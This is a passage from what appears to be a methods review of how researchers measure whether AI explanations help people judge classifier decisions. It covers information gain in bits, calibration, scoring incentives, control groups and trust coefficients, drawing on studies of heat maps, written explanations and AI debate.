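The researchers recorded people's errors as well as how much their answers changed. They used a more accurate and a less accurate AI system, and created poor explanations by pairing one system's prediction with the other's explanation. With the more accurate system, people who saw the matching explanation changed their answers less than people who saw none, but ended up with smaller errors. A researcher who measured only the change would have concluded that the explanation reduced the AI's influence, and missed that it helped.

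The paper's discussion contradicts this result by describing explanations as a "trust bonus" that increased the shift. But in the reported tests for the more accurate system, matching explanations reduced the shift and mismatched ones made no significant difference. The tests are better evidence than the discussion. With the less accurate system, matching explanations led to smaller errors than mismatched ones, but not significantly smaller than no explanation.

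People whose first prediction was further from the true grade also tended to change it more, with a correlation of 0.31. Shafti and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people who perform worse rely more on the AI. Part of the correlation may arise because someone who starts far from the true grade usually also starts far from an accurate AI prediction, and so has further to move.

### A study that measured information gain in bits

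No published study appears to have scored, in bits, users' belief in a classifier's decision before and after an explanation. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, using the same formula to measure how much people learned from arguments.

The judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Each question had two possible answers, and the judge first gave a probability for each. In a debate, two experts who could read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted short passages. In a consultancy, one expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The judge could ask questions, updated the probabilities after each round, and decided when to stop. The experts were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others.

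The consultancy resembles a classifier with a written explanation, because the judge hears reasons for one answer from a source that may be wrong. Michael and colleagues reported the average gain per round. Multiplying that by the average number of rounds gives a rough gain per session. The last column shows what a judge starting at 50% would have gained by always stating the table's accuracy as their belief.

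| Setting | Final accuracy | Gain per round (bits) | Rounds | Gain per session (bits) | Gain if belief matched accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 0.09 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 78% | 0.00 | 3.8 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 80% | 0.01 | 4.2 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Judges in the human consultancies chose the right answer 74% of the time, far more often than they would have by guessing, yet they gained almost no information. Their confident mistakes cancelled most of what they gained on their right answers. In a study that recorded only accuracy, these sessions would have looked successful.

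These figures probably overstate what a classifier's explanation could do. The experts quoted from a story that the judges couldn't see, whereas an explanation usually draws on an input that the user already has. The judges were also unusually well prepared, since the 19 participants took turns as judges and experts, and most were experienced debaters or members of the research team.

GPT-4 was also far weaker than current models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. In its human experiments, a total of 507 people chose between two statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100, before and after reading the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but went from 51.25% to 48.75% after a conversation with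 a single AI adviser. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve.

One-sided advice can also raise confidence in wrong answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), some people with mainstream views misjudged a claim about COVID-19 both before and after hearing AI arguments. Their confidence rose by 20.0% after advice from one side and by 9.9% after a debate. Most written explanations are also one-sided, since they give reasons only for the model's answer. But the advisers in these experiments argued for a randomly assigned answer, so they were wrong more often than a useful classifier would be.

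### Calibration and discrimination in practice

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) separated calibration from discrimination in an experiment on AI predictions. In it, 300 novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells with the right answer shown after each, then 100 with an AI prediction shown after each, and finally a test set with neither.

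The predictions came from one image network that was 94% accurate. A third of the participants saw its original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another third saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and the rest saw only the labels.

Half of the cells were blasts, so the uncertainty term in the Brier score was 0.25. The score is this term minus discrimination plus miscalibration. For the group that saw the cautious probabilities, the scores were approximately

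0.250 − 0.058 + 0.063 = 0.255 before seeing the AI, and

0.250 − 0.068 + 0.041 = 0.223 in the final test.

At first, these participants scored slightly worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. About two thirds of their improvement came from better calibration, which did not improve in the other two groups. Their discrimination also improved slightly, but not clearly more than in the other groups.

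People who saw the cautious probabilities therefore learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells they could be more certain about. According to the study's fitted curves, when participants in this group said 90%, the cell was a blast about 68% of the time at first and about 77% of the time in the final test.

Researchers could split the beliefs stated before and after an explanation in the same way. Hegeman and colleagues did not test explanations, and their participants judged the cells rather than whether the network was right about them.

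Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured belief in the decision in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They had 301 people read a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each was correct. They measured discrimination as how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78% for the models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

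The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People believed answers with short explanations more than answers with only this kind of statement, and they believed answers with long explanations most. But the explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, and the statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

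Participants stated their belief only once, after reading the explanation, so Steyvers and colleagues could not measure how much any individual's belief changed. Their data could still provide an average information gain, because different people saw the same question with different explanations. The beliefs of people who read statements without reasons could serve as the baseline for those of people who also read reasons.

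### Problems in asking for probabilities

People who have given one answer may stay close to it even if they learn something new. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, participants switched to the AI's conflicting answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was lowest, but only 35.9% of the time when it was highest. This could be anchoring, or it could be good sense, since people who feel sure may have better reasons for their answer. An experiment can check by asking some participants for their belief only after the explanation. If their average log score matches that of people who answered twice, asking the first question probably didn't make the later beliefs less accurate.

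In some of their experiments, Carro and colleagues asked participants about a related claim after the debate, to keep them from repeating their earlier answer. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant. This method tests whether what participants learned carries over to new questions, so it can't replace measuring their belief about the same decision a second time.

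Asking the same question twice can also suggest that the answer ought to change. In Yao's experiment, people who saw no AI output changed only 3.1% of their labels, but their confidence still rose by 2.2 points, over 40% of the rise among people who saw the classifier's label. To correct for this drift, researchers can include trials that show nothing new between the two questions and subtract the change they measure there. They can also tell participants that keeping the first answer is often right, and start the second slider from a blank position.

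Rounding lowers the log score most near 0 and 100%. Almost half of the first answers that Hegeman and colleagues collected were at most 10% or at least 90%. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Judges with that record would average −0.53 bits if they said 88%, but −0.81 bits if they rounded up to 99%.

Limiting the allowed answers reduces the damage from extreme answers, but participants also need to see how much such answers can lower their score. The interface in the debate experiment showed judges the score they would receive if each answer proved correct, and updated it as they changed the probabilities. People who are almost certain need a way to express it, so a study might let them enter "1 in 200" instead of making them choose between 99% and 100%.

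Phrases such as "fairly confident" mean different probabilities to different people. Numeric scales have the same problem if their endpoints are vague. Carro and colleagues labelled 0 "not at all confident" and 100 "extremely confident". A person guessing between two statements has a 50% chance of being right, but could reasonably mark 0 on this scale. Yao converted confidence directly into probability, so someone who chose "true" with a confidence of 20 was counted as 80% sure that the item was fake.

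A clearer question is "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that this decision is correct?", with 50% labelled "as likely right as wrong". If a study has already used a verbal scale, researchers can replace each rating with the share of answers with that rating that were right, estimated from a separate set of items. This preserves how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, but it corrects people's miscalibration instead of measuring it.

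Payment should reward participants for reporting their probabilities honestly. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer. This gave participants a reason to solve the puzzles but not to report their confidence accurately. Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard by their log score, minus 0.05 bits for each extra round. The deduction discouraged judges from prolonging a session for little benefit. Because it didn't depend on the probabilities they stated, judges could still expect their best score by reporting honestly.

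Hegeman and colleagues offered a $4 bonus and set each person's chance of winning it at 1 minus their Brier score. A chance of a fixed prize works better than a payment that varies with the score, which might lead people who dislike risk to hedge toward 50%. Researchers can use the log score the same way. If beliefs must stay between 1% and 99%, the log score ranges from −6.64 to −0.01, and researchers can rescale it to a chance between 0 and 100%.

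The incentive was weak, however. Someone who always answered 50% would have had a 75% chance of the bonus, and 77% of participants won it, so their effort earned them only about eight cents more on average. A larger prize would give people more reason to answer carefully. The instructions can explain the rule without a formula. Hegeman and colleagues told participants that greater certainty would help if they were right but hurt them sharply if they were wrong.

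Paying participants can't make them well calibrated if they lack the skill. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which neither scoring rules nor feedback on outcomes improved calibration. Even honest, well-paid participants may therefore be overconfident before and after an explanation, so researchers need to measure calibration at both points.

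## Experiments that compare users with and without explanations

Asking users to state the same belief twice can affect their second answer. Researchers can avoid this by showing the explanation to only some users and having everyone judge the same decisions. If they assign users to the two groups at random, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from what they saw.

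Comparing separate groups adds noise because some people judge decisions better than others. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had groups of about 30 people judge an image classifier's labels. Within each group, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 8 points, two groups of 30 would typically differ by about two points by chance alone.

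Most of these experiments record only whether the user accepted or rejected each decision. Researchers can't calculate information gain from these answers because it requires a probability, but they can measure, in bits, how well users told correct decisions from wrong ones.

### What each comparison group rules out

Every user sees the input. What else the comparison group sees determines what the experiment measures.

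| The comparison group also sees | The difference measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The decision and the explanation together |
| The decision | Everything the explanation adds, including the effect of having one at all |
| The decision and the classifier's confidence | What the explanation adds to a number the classifier already produces |
| The decision and a placebo or random explanation | What the content of the explanation adds |

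*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) shows why a control group without any AI output isn't enough. In the study, 300 people each judged 50 profiles. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and the other half predicted whether a person had a high income. Some saw only the profile, some also saw a classifier's prediction, and some saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing features that determined the prediction regardless of the other features.

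On the income task, people who saw the classifier's predictions were significantly more accurate than people with no AI, whether or not they also saw explanations. The two AI groups did not differ significantly. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the predictions. On the reoffending task, none of the groups differed significantly. Participants followed the classifier more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations made no significant difference to how often they followed it. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

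A placebo explanation, such as a random heat map, is useful because a display can change people's judgements without informing them. Looking at it takes time and draws attention back to the input, and it may make the system seem more competent. If users do equally well with the placebo and the real explanation, the content of the real one didn't help them. But users might do better with the real explanation only because the placebo confused them, so a thorough experiment also includes a group without any explanation.

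### Getting bits from yes/no judgements

Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time. Explanations raise the share of its correct decisions that users accept from 90% to 95%, and the share of its wrong decisions that they accept from 60% to 75%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions accepted | 84% | 91% |
| Judgement accuracy | 80% | 81% |
| Chance that an accepted decision is correct | 85.7% | 83.5% |
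| Chance that a rejected decision is correct | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Mutual information between acceptance and correctness (bits) | 0.065 | 0.045 |

Judgement accuracy is the share of decisions that users rightly accept or rightly reject. With explanations, users gain 4 percentage points by accepting an additional 5% of the correct decisions, which make up 80% of the total, and lose 3 points by accepting an additional 15% of the wrong ones. The explanations therefore do more harm than good if accepting a wrong decision is more than 4/3 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. Accuracy can also be high for uncritical users, since someone who accepted every decision would score 80%.

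To calculate the mutual information, let c be the classifier's accuracy, a₁ the share of correct decisions that users accept, and a₀ the share of wrong ones. Overall, they accept a = ca₁ + (1 − c)a₀. If H(x) is the entropy of a belief of x, then

mutual information = H(a) − cH(a₁) − (1 − c)H(a₀).

This gives 0.634 − 0.8 × 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.971 = 0.065 bits without explanations, and 0.436 − 0.8 × 0.286 − 0.2 × 0.811 = 0.045 bits with them.

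The result is the average information that an onlooker gains from learning whether the user accepted the decision, given that the onlooker already knows the classifier is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, a rejection lowers the onlooker's belief that the decision is right from 80% to 50%. With explanations, a rejection is stronger evidence and lowers it to 44.4%, but users reject only 9% of decisions instead of 16%, so the onlooker learns less on average.

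The users' own information gain could differ from the mutual information calculated from their yes/no answers. They might accept one decision with 95% belief and another with 55%, but both are recorded as a yes. Their beliefs might also be badly calibrated. Mutual information measures only how strongly their answers differ between correct and wrong decisions, so it stays positive even if they accept wrong decisions more often than correct ones.

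Part of the fall comes from users becoming more willing to accept any decision, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, assumes that people form an impression of how trustworthy each decision looks and accept the decision if that impression exceeds a cutoff. If impressions of correct and wrong decisions follow normal curves of equal width, the means of the curves are 1.03 standard deviations apart without explanations and 0.97 with them. By this measure, users with explanations can tell correct decisions from wrong ones almost as well as users without them, but they use a lower cutoff. Asking users for the probability that each decision is correct would show this directly.

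Judgement accuracy also depends on the share of decisions that are wrong. If half were wrong, the same acceptance rates would mean that accuracy fell from 65% to 60%. A balanced test set makes over-reliance easier to see, but it doesn't show how accurate users would be in normal use.

Detecting such changes takes many judgements. A fall from 0.065 to 0.045 bits would be two standard errors from zero with roughly 3,600 independent judgements in each group. The one-point rise in accuracy would need more than 12,000 per group to reach the same threshold. Small samples also inflate the estimate of mutual information slightly, by about 0.7 bits divided by the number of judgements.

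Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, describe a real case like this example. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting deceptive text, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People were more accurate with explanations, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the explanations tended to make them accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Because the AI was so much better than the participants, accepting more of its answers was enough to raise their accuracy.

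### Heat maps and similar examples

Nguyen and colleagues tested 320 people online with ResNet-34, an image network that explanation researchers often used at the time. Each person saw photographs with the network's label and confidence score, and said whether each label was right. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw heat maps of the network's decision, one group's made by Grad-CAM and the other's by Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the pixels that most increase the network's score for the label. As a kind of placebo, a fourth group saw heat maps from a separate program that ignored the classifier and found the most prominent object in each picture. The last group saw the three training images from the predicted category that most resembled the photograph.

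Half of the participants judged everyday categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and half judged dog breeds. The table covers ordinary photographs, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. The researchers did not calculate the values in bits, which are derived here from the acceptance rates.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | Bits | Dogs: right / wrong labels accepted | Bits |
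|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85.6% / 39.2% | 0.175 | 75.1% / 58.3% | 0.023 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% / 40.6% | 0.200 | 77.9% / 60.5% | 0.026 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% / 39.7% | 0.182 | 79.0% / 67.5% | 0.012 |
| Classifier-independent heat map | 83.8% / 39.6% | 0.156 | 71.2% / 53.8% | 0.023 |
| Three similar images | 89.3% / 36.7% | 0.231 | 79.6% / 67.0% | 0.015 |

The similar images did best on everyday categories. The baseline was demanding, because everyone had already read a definition of the label and seen three random photographs from the category. But with 600 to 700 judgements per group, each ImageNet figure has a standard error of about 0.03 bits, so even this advantage over the confidence score could be due to chance.

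The photographs suggest why the similar images might help with everyday categories but not with dogs. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", the similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so users had a reason to doubt the label. When the network confused two dog breeds, the similar images often showed a nearly identical dog, which seemed to confirm the wrong label.

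The full experiment also included photographs that the researchers had altered to make the network misclassify them, so two thirds of the labels were wrong. On dogs, people who saw only the confidence score were right 61.7% of the time. Accuracy was significantly lower for people shown similar images (57.2%) and for those shown Extremal Perturbation (56.7%). With so many wrong labels, any display that led people to accept more labels was likely to reduce their accuracy.

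The result for dogs reverses when the mix of easy and hard photographs is typical. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the ordinary photographs to match how often each kind occurs in the full collection. Accuracy was then 82.9% with the similar images and 76.5% with the confidence score alone. The network labels about 71% of dog photographs correctly with high confidence, and the similar images raised acceptance of those labels from 87% to 97%. By a rough reconstruction, mutual information also rises, from about 0.03 to 0.05 bits. An explanation can therefore help on the usual mix of decisions even if it does harm on a set chosen to include many mistakes.

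On the full ImageNet test, accuracy did not differ significantly between Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and the classifier-independent heat map. Accuracy was significantly higher with the similar images than with Grad-CAM or the classifier-independent heat map. In a small test with 11 machine-learning researchers, accuracy was also higher with the similar images (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

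In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) measured how often people believed correct and wrong predictions when they saw an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and an explanation of one prediction, without the predicted label, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image and displays it as a heat map. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs.

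| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Bits, if half are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.002 |
| Birds: BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.027 |
| Birds: ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.030 |
| Birds: ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.001 |
| ImageNet: Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.019 |
| ImageNet: BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.000 |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to read an explanation as support for the prediction. They did not include a group without explanations, arguing that it would have no relevant information with the labels hidden. That is a fair argument for discrimination between right and wrong predictions, which would be close to zero in such a group. But the studies can't show whether the explanations raised belief,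 since people might believe most predictions from any system. A placebo group could have tested this.

In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible labels and chose the label they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right, but only 26% of the time, about chance, when it was wrong. Participants still said that a network without explanations would need to be 6 to 11 points more accurate before they would choose it.

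### Sound and faulty explanations

If users read explanations critically, a faulty one should make them more cautious. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested this in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* by asking 1,058 people to estimate the ages of people in photographs. Most groups saw predictions from the same model, so only the display around the prediction varied between those groups.

The non-faulty heat maps came from that model and highlighted details such as the areas around the eyes. The first kind of faulty map came from a model trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age, so these maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random maps were blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to the face or any model.

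| What participants saw besides the photograph | Average error (years) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Prediction | 8.4 |
| Prediction and sound heat map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and heat map from the background-trained model | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random heat map | 8.7 |
| Prediction from an AI named Pat, with a picture | 8.0 |

The predictions helped, but adding any of the heat maps made no significant difference to accuracy. The groups ranked in the order one would expect if the quality of the heat maps mattered a little. But giving the model a name and a face worked as well as showing the sound heat maps, although it gave users no information about how the model reached its predictions. The study had a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference between groups, so large benefits are unlikely.

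Chu and colleagues also measured how close people's guesses were to the model's prediction. They call this trust, although it measures how closely people followed the model, not how likely they thought it was to be right. The faulty maps did not significantly reduce this measure, even when the prediction was inaccurate. This evidence is weaker because the random maps could still have moved guesses up to 1.5 years further from the prediction, a sizeable share of the usual distance.

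Some participants noticed that the maps made no sense but followed the predictions anyway because the ages seemed plausible. On average, participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, and the sound ones 5.4. A user who can judge the prediction directly has little reason to study the map, so faulty maps might matter more when people can't estimate the answer themselves.

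### Explanations against confidence scores

Zhang and colleagues compared explanations with the classifier's confidence score. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and chose between the two answers. The researchers selected 40 cases per participant so that the AI's confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 100%. On these cases, the AI was right 75% of the time and participants alone about 65%.

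The main experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. Participants who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was high. Those who didn't see the score switched about equally often at every level of confidence. Another nine people saw a bar chart of how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. They also switched about equally often at every level of confidence, and their switching did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction.

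Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit from the bar chart, and the researchers recruited them separately instead of randomly assigning them alongside the others. But the confidence score had a clear effect even with groups of this size, so the bar chart probably didn't have an equally strong one. The chart contained much of the same information as the score, since evenly balanced bars indicate an uncertain prediction, but participants apparently didn't read it that way.

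The classifier's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. With cases spread evenly over this range, a user who believed the probabilities would gain about 0.08 bits of information per decision over someone who knew only that the classifier was right 75% of the time. To help, an explanation shown beside the probability would have to add information beyond that.

Even so, the confidence score did not significantly improve people's final accuracy. The score contained information about whether the AI was right, but it never fell below 50%, so someone with no other information should still have accepted every prediction. To benefit from a low score, participants needed a better answer of their own, but the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them.

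### Written explanations from language models

The experiments above date from 2020 to 2022, so the classifiers and explanation methods they tested are now outdated. More recent studies have tested written explanations, but they also used models far weaker than the best now available.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied how people judge a model's answers about an image they can't see, as when a blind user asks about a photograph. Participants read a question about a hidden picture, a model's answer and its written explanation, then said whether the answer was right or wrong, or that they were unsure. The answers came from LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small model that processes images and text, and half of them were wrong.

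The researchers tested whether showing users a score for the quality of the explanation would help. The score was the product of two measures, visual fidelity and contrastiveness. Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that another model, GPT-4o, judged to be in the picture. Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives. One control group saw the explanation without a score, and another saw it with a random score. For each of two sets of questions, every group had 30 people, who judged 10 questions each.

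On A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice common-sense questions, the combined score raised judgement accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over the explanation alone. People believed incorrect answers 15.4 points less often and doubted correct ones 5.3 points less often, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. Scores with real content also led to higher accuracy than the random score, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing a number. Relabelling the score as a general "AI confidence" made little difference.

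An ideal user could benefit here too, because the score uses a picture that the user can't see. The score also includes a second opinion from a stronger model, so part of the benefit may have little to do with the explanation. LLaVA's own confidence in its answer would have been a useful extra control. On a larger set of A-OKVQA questions, this confidence was better calibrated than the combined score, with an average error of 0.046 compared with 0.164, but the combined score was better calibrated on harder questions from university subjects.

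The accuracy figures leave out "unsure" answers. If a score changes which questions people feel able to answer, the groups' accuracy figures cover different sets of questions. Asking for probabilities would avoid this, because an unsure participant could answer 50%.

Everyone in the main experiment saw explanations, so it measured what the score added to the explanations but could not measure what the explanations added to the answers. In a follow-up, the same people gave a judgement after seeing the answer, again after the explanation and again after the score. Their accuracy rose as they received more information. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised users' belief in the answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The results may differ because a description of a hidden picture can tell users something new, while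 reasons for a trivia answer may only make the answer sound better.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of written explanation in a fact-checking task with 208 people. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), includes the same experiment. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B, used two documents to judge whether a claim was true or false. Participants saw its verdict, its certainty as a percentage and one of three texts. A verdict explanation gave reasons for the verdict. An uncertainty explanation described where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted, and how this affected the model's certainty. The control text only repeated the verdict and the percentage, so it resembled a placebo but gave no irrelevant reasons.

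All participants could open the two documents. In early trials, the researchers asked participants whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked instead whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong and whichever text they saw. They also found the explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very certain. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. These are self-reports, so they don't show whether the explanations helped anyone recognize a wrong verdict.

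Participants relied on the documents less when they had a written explanation, but went back to the documents when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. An explanation can therefore leave users with less information if they read it instead of a more informative source. An experiment accounts for this loss if its comparison group has the documents but no explanation. If nobody could open the documents, the same explanation might appear more useful than it would be to people who could.

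The choice that Warren and colleagues offered also differs from judging whether the verdict is correct. Someone who thinks a verdict is 80% likely to be right might still prefer more research before publishing it. An explanation could therefore change that person's belief without changing their choice, or the reverse. Also asking each participant for the probability that the verdict was correct would measure belief separately from choice.

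## Experiments on predicting what the classifier decided

Some experiments hide the classifier's decision and compare it with the label people choose. They measure information about the classifier's output, not about whether that output is correct. Whether the two amounts of information are equal depends on what the person already knows.

Suppose a photograph shows either a husky or a wolf, and the classifier chooses between those two labels. Someone who recognizes the animal can work out from the classifier's output whether it was right, and vice versa. For this person, an explanation provides exactly as many bits of information about the output as about whether it was right. An ordinary user already sees the output, so an explanation can help them only by providing information about the animal.

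The gap is widest for an explanation that only prints the first letter of the decision. If the classifier chooses each of two labels half the time, the letter gives one bit to someone predicting a hidden decision and zero bits to someone who can see it. With more than two labels, the two amounts can differ even for a person who recognizes the animal, because that person can know the classifier was wrong without knowing which wrong label it chose.

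### Information transfer rate

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, proposed a measure in bits per second. They assumed that people understand an explanation intuitively if it helps them reproduce the classifier's decisions quickly and accurately. Their information transfer rate is

ITR = I(H; M) / t,

where I(H; M) is the mutual information between people's labels H and the model's predictions M, and t is the average response time. They judge an explanation by how much it raises this rate above that of people who see no explanation.

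The experiments tested the measure with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and labelled film reviews as positive or negative. A simple classifier based on word counts did the same tasks with about 87% accuracy on each, but the workers never saw its predictions. Nine workers labelled each text. Each worker saw the text either without highlights or with three words highlighted by LIME or COVAR. COVAR picks the text's words that are most strongly associated with the predicted category across a large set of other texts.

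| | Correct labels | Seconds per text | ITR with predictions (bits/s) | ITR with true labels (bits/s) | Trust coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films: no highlights | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.713 |
| Films: LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.961 |
| Films: COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 1.215 |
| Books: no highlights | 61.7% | 8.67 | 0.156 | 0.165 | 0.946 |
| Books: LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.956 |
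| Books: COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 | 0.189 | 0.197 | 0.959 |

Both methods made workers faster and more accurate. On film reviews, COVAR raised the rate to 3.6 times its original value.

In a separate experiment on books, Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words as a control. The rate was 4.5% lower than without highlights, which suggests that LIME and COVAR helped because of the words they chose. But the trust coefficient with random highlights was only 0.673, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the 4.5% refers to the rate with predictions, the rate with true labels must have been about 0.22 bits per second, higher than with COVAR. This experiment may have used different workers or books.

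### Speed and accuracy in one number

Multiplying each rate by the response time gives the information per text. On film reviews, COVAR raised the information per text from about 0.18 to 0.48 bits, a factor of 2.7. The rest of the increase in the rate came from workers answering a third faster. On books, COVAR raised the information per text by 13% and the workers' speed by 7%.

Dividing bits by seconds can favour a less informative explanation. If one explanation provides 0.4 bits in four seconds and another provides 0.8 bits in ten, the first has the higher rate, at 0.10 bits per second compared with 0.08. This ranking makes sense for a company that pays workers to label thousands of reviews. A doctor deciding on an operation would probably spend six more seconds to get twice the information. Reporting the bits and the seconds separately would let readers make that choice.

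Highlights that reveal the prediction also raise the rate. If all three highlighted words in a mixed review are compliments, a worker can guess that the review is positive without reading the rest. This saves time when the classifier is right, but it can lead the worker to repeat the classifier's mistakes.

### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann designed a second measure, the trust coefficient, to detect this problem. It is the information transfer rate calculated with the model's predictions, divided by the rate calculated with the true labels. A value above 1 means that people's labels carry more information about the predictions than about the truth. The coefficient of 1.215 for COVAR on film reviews is therefore a sign that workers trusted the model too much.

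The following figures are rough estimates from the published results. When the classifier was right, the share of workers who chose the same label rose from about 80% without highlights to 91% with COVAR. When it was wrong, the share who made the same mistake rose from about a third to three fifths. Workers became more accurate overall because the classifier was usually right. But the mutual information between whether a worker agreed with the classifier and whether the classifier was right fell from about 0.08 to 0.05 bits. Workers' labels therefore became less useful for finding the classifier's mistakes, even though COVAR more than tripled the information transfer rate.

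*More Than Words* (2021) instead calculates the rate with true labels, partly to detect when explanations lead people to follow wrong predictions blindly. That rate would not have revealed this problem here, because it more than doubled with COVAR. The workers gained more from following correct predictions than they lost by following wrong ones.

The trust coefficient was useful as a warning, but its values are hard to interpret. Response time appears in both rates and cancels out, so the coefficient doesn't take into account how long people spend on a decision, although Schmidt and Biessmann say it does. A value of 1 isn't a natural target either. A worker who labelled every film review correctly would score about 0.44, because the classifier labels only 87% of them correctly. This worker would be right every time they disagreed with the classifier, yet Miller describes values below 1 as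 unwarranted distrust and 1 as perfectly calibrated trust. Even workers who saw no highlights, and so had nothing to trust, scored 0.713 on films and 0.946 on books, probably because many of the texts that were difficult for them were also difficult for the classifier, which had the same words to go on.

Miller mainly objects that the coefficient measures agreement rather than reliance, because the workers could not have chosen to rely on a classifier they didn't know about. Miller suggests showing people a task without the classifier's decision or the explanation, and asking whether they want to answer it themselves or let the classifier answer. Because researchers know which decisions are correct, they can count how often people wrongly rely on the classifier and how often they wrongly reject it.

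This change would make the experiment test reliance, and researchers could calculate the mutual information between whether a person chooses the classifier and whether the classifier is right. But this would measure what people had learned from earlier explanations about when the classifier tends to be right, not whether an explanation helps someone judge the decision displayed beside it.

Miller also calls the quantity in the information transfer rate "information gain". It is the mutual information between two sets of labels, and the workers never stated a belief.

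### People who expect the classifier to agree with them

People asked to predict a classifier's decision usually start from their own answer, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. They showed participants photographs with two possible labels and asked which one the classifier had chosen. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, so someone who always named the true category would have correctly predicted only a third of its decisions.

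The explanations came from Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses examples by simulating a learner. The researchers used an image network as the simulated learner and selected the training pictures most likely to lead it to the classifier's decision. They made the heat maps the same way, treating pixels as the examples. The table compares 76 people who saw no explanation with 66 who saw the selected pictures and heat maps.

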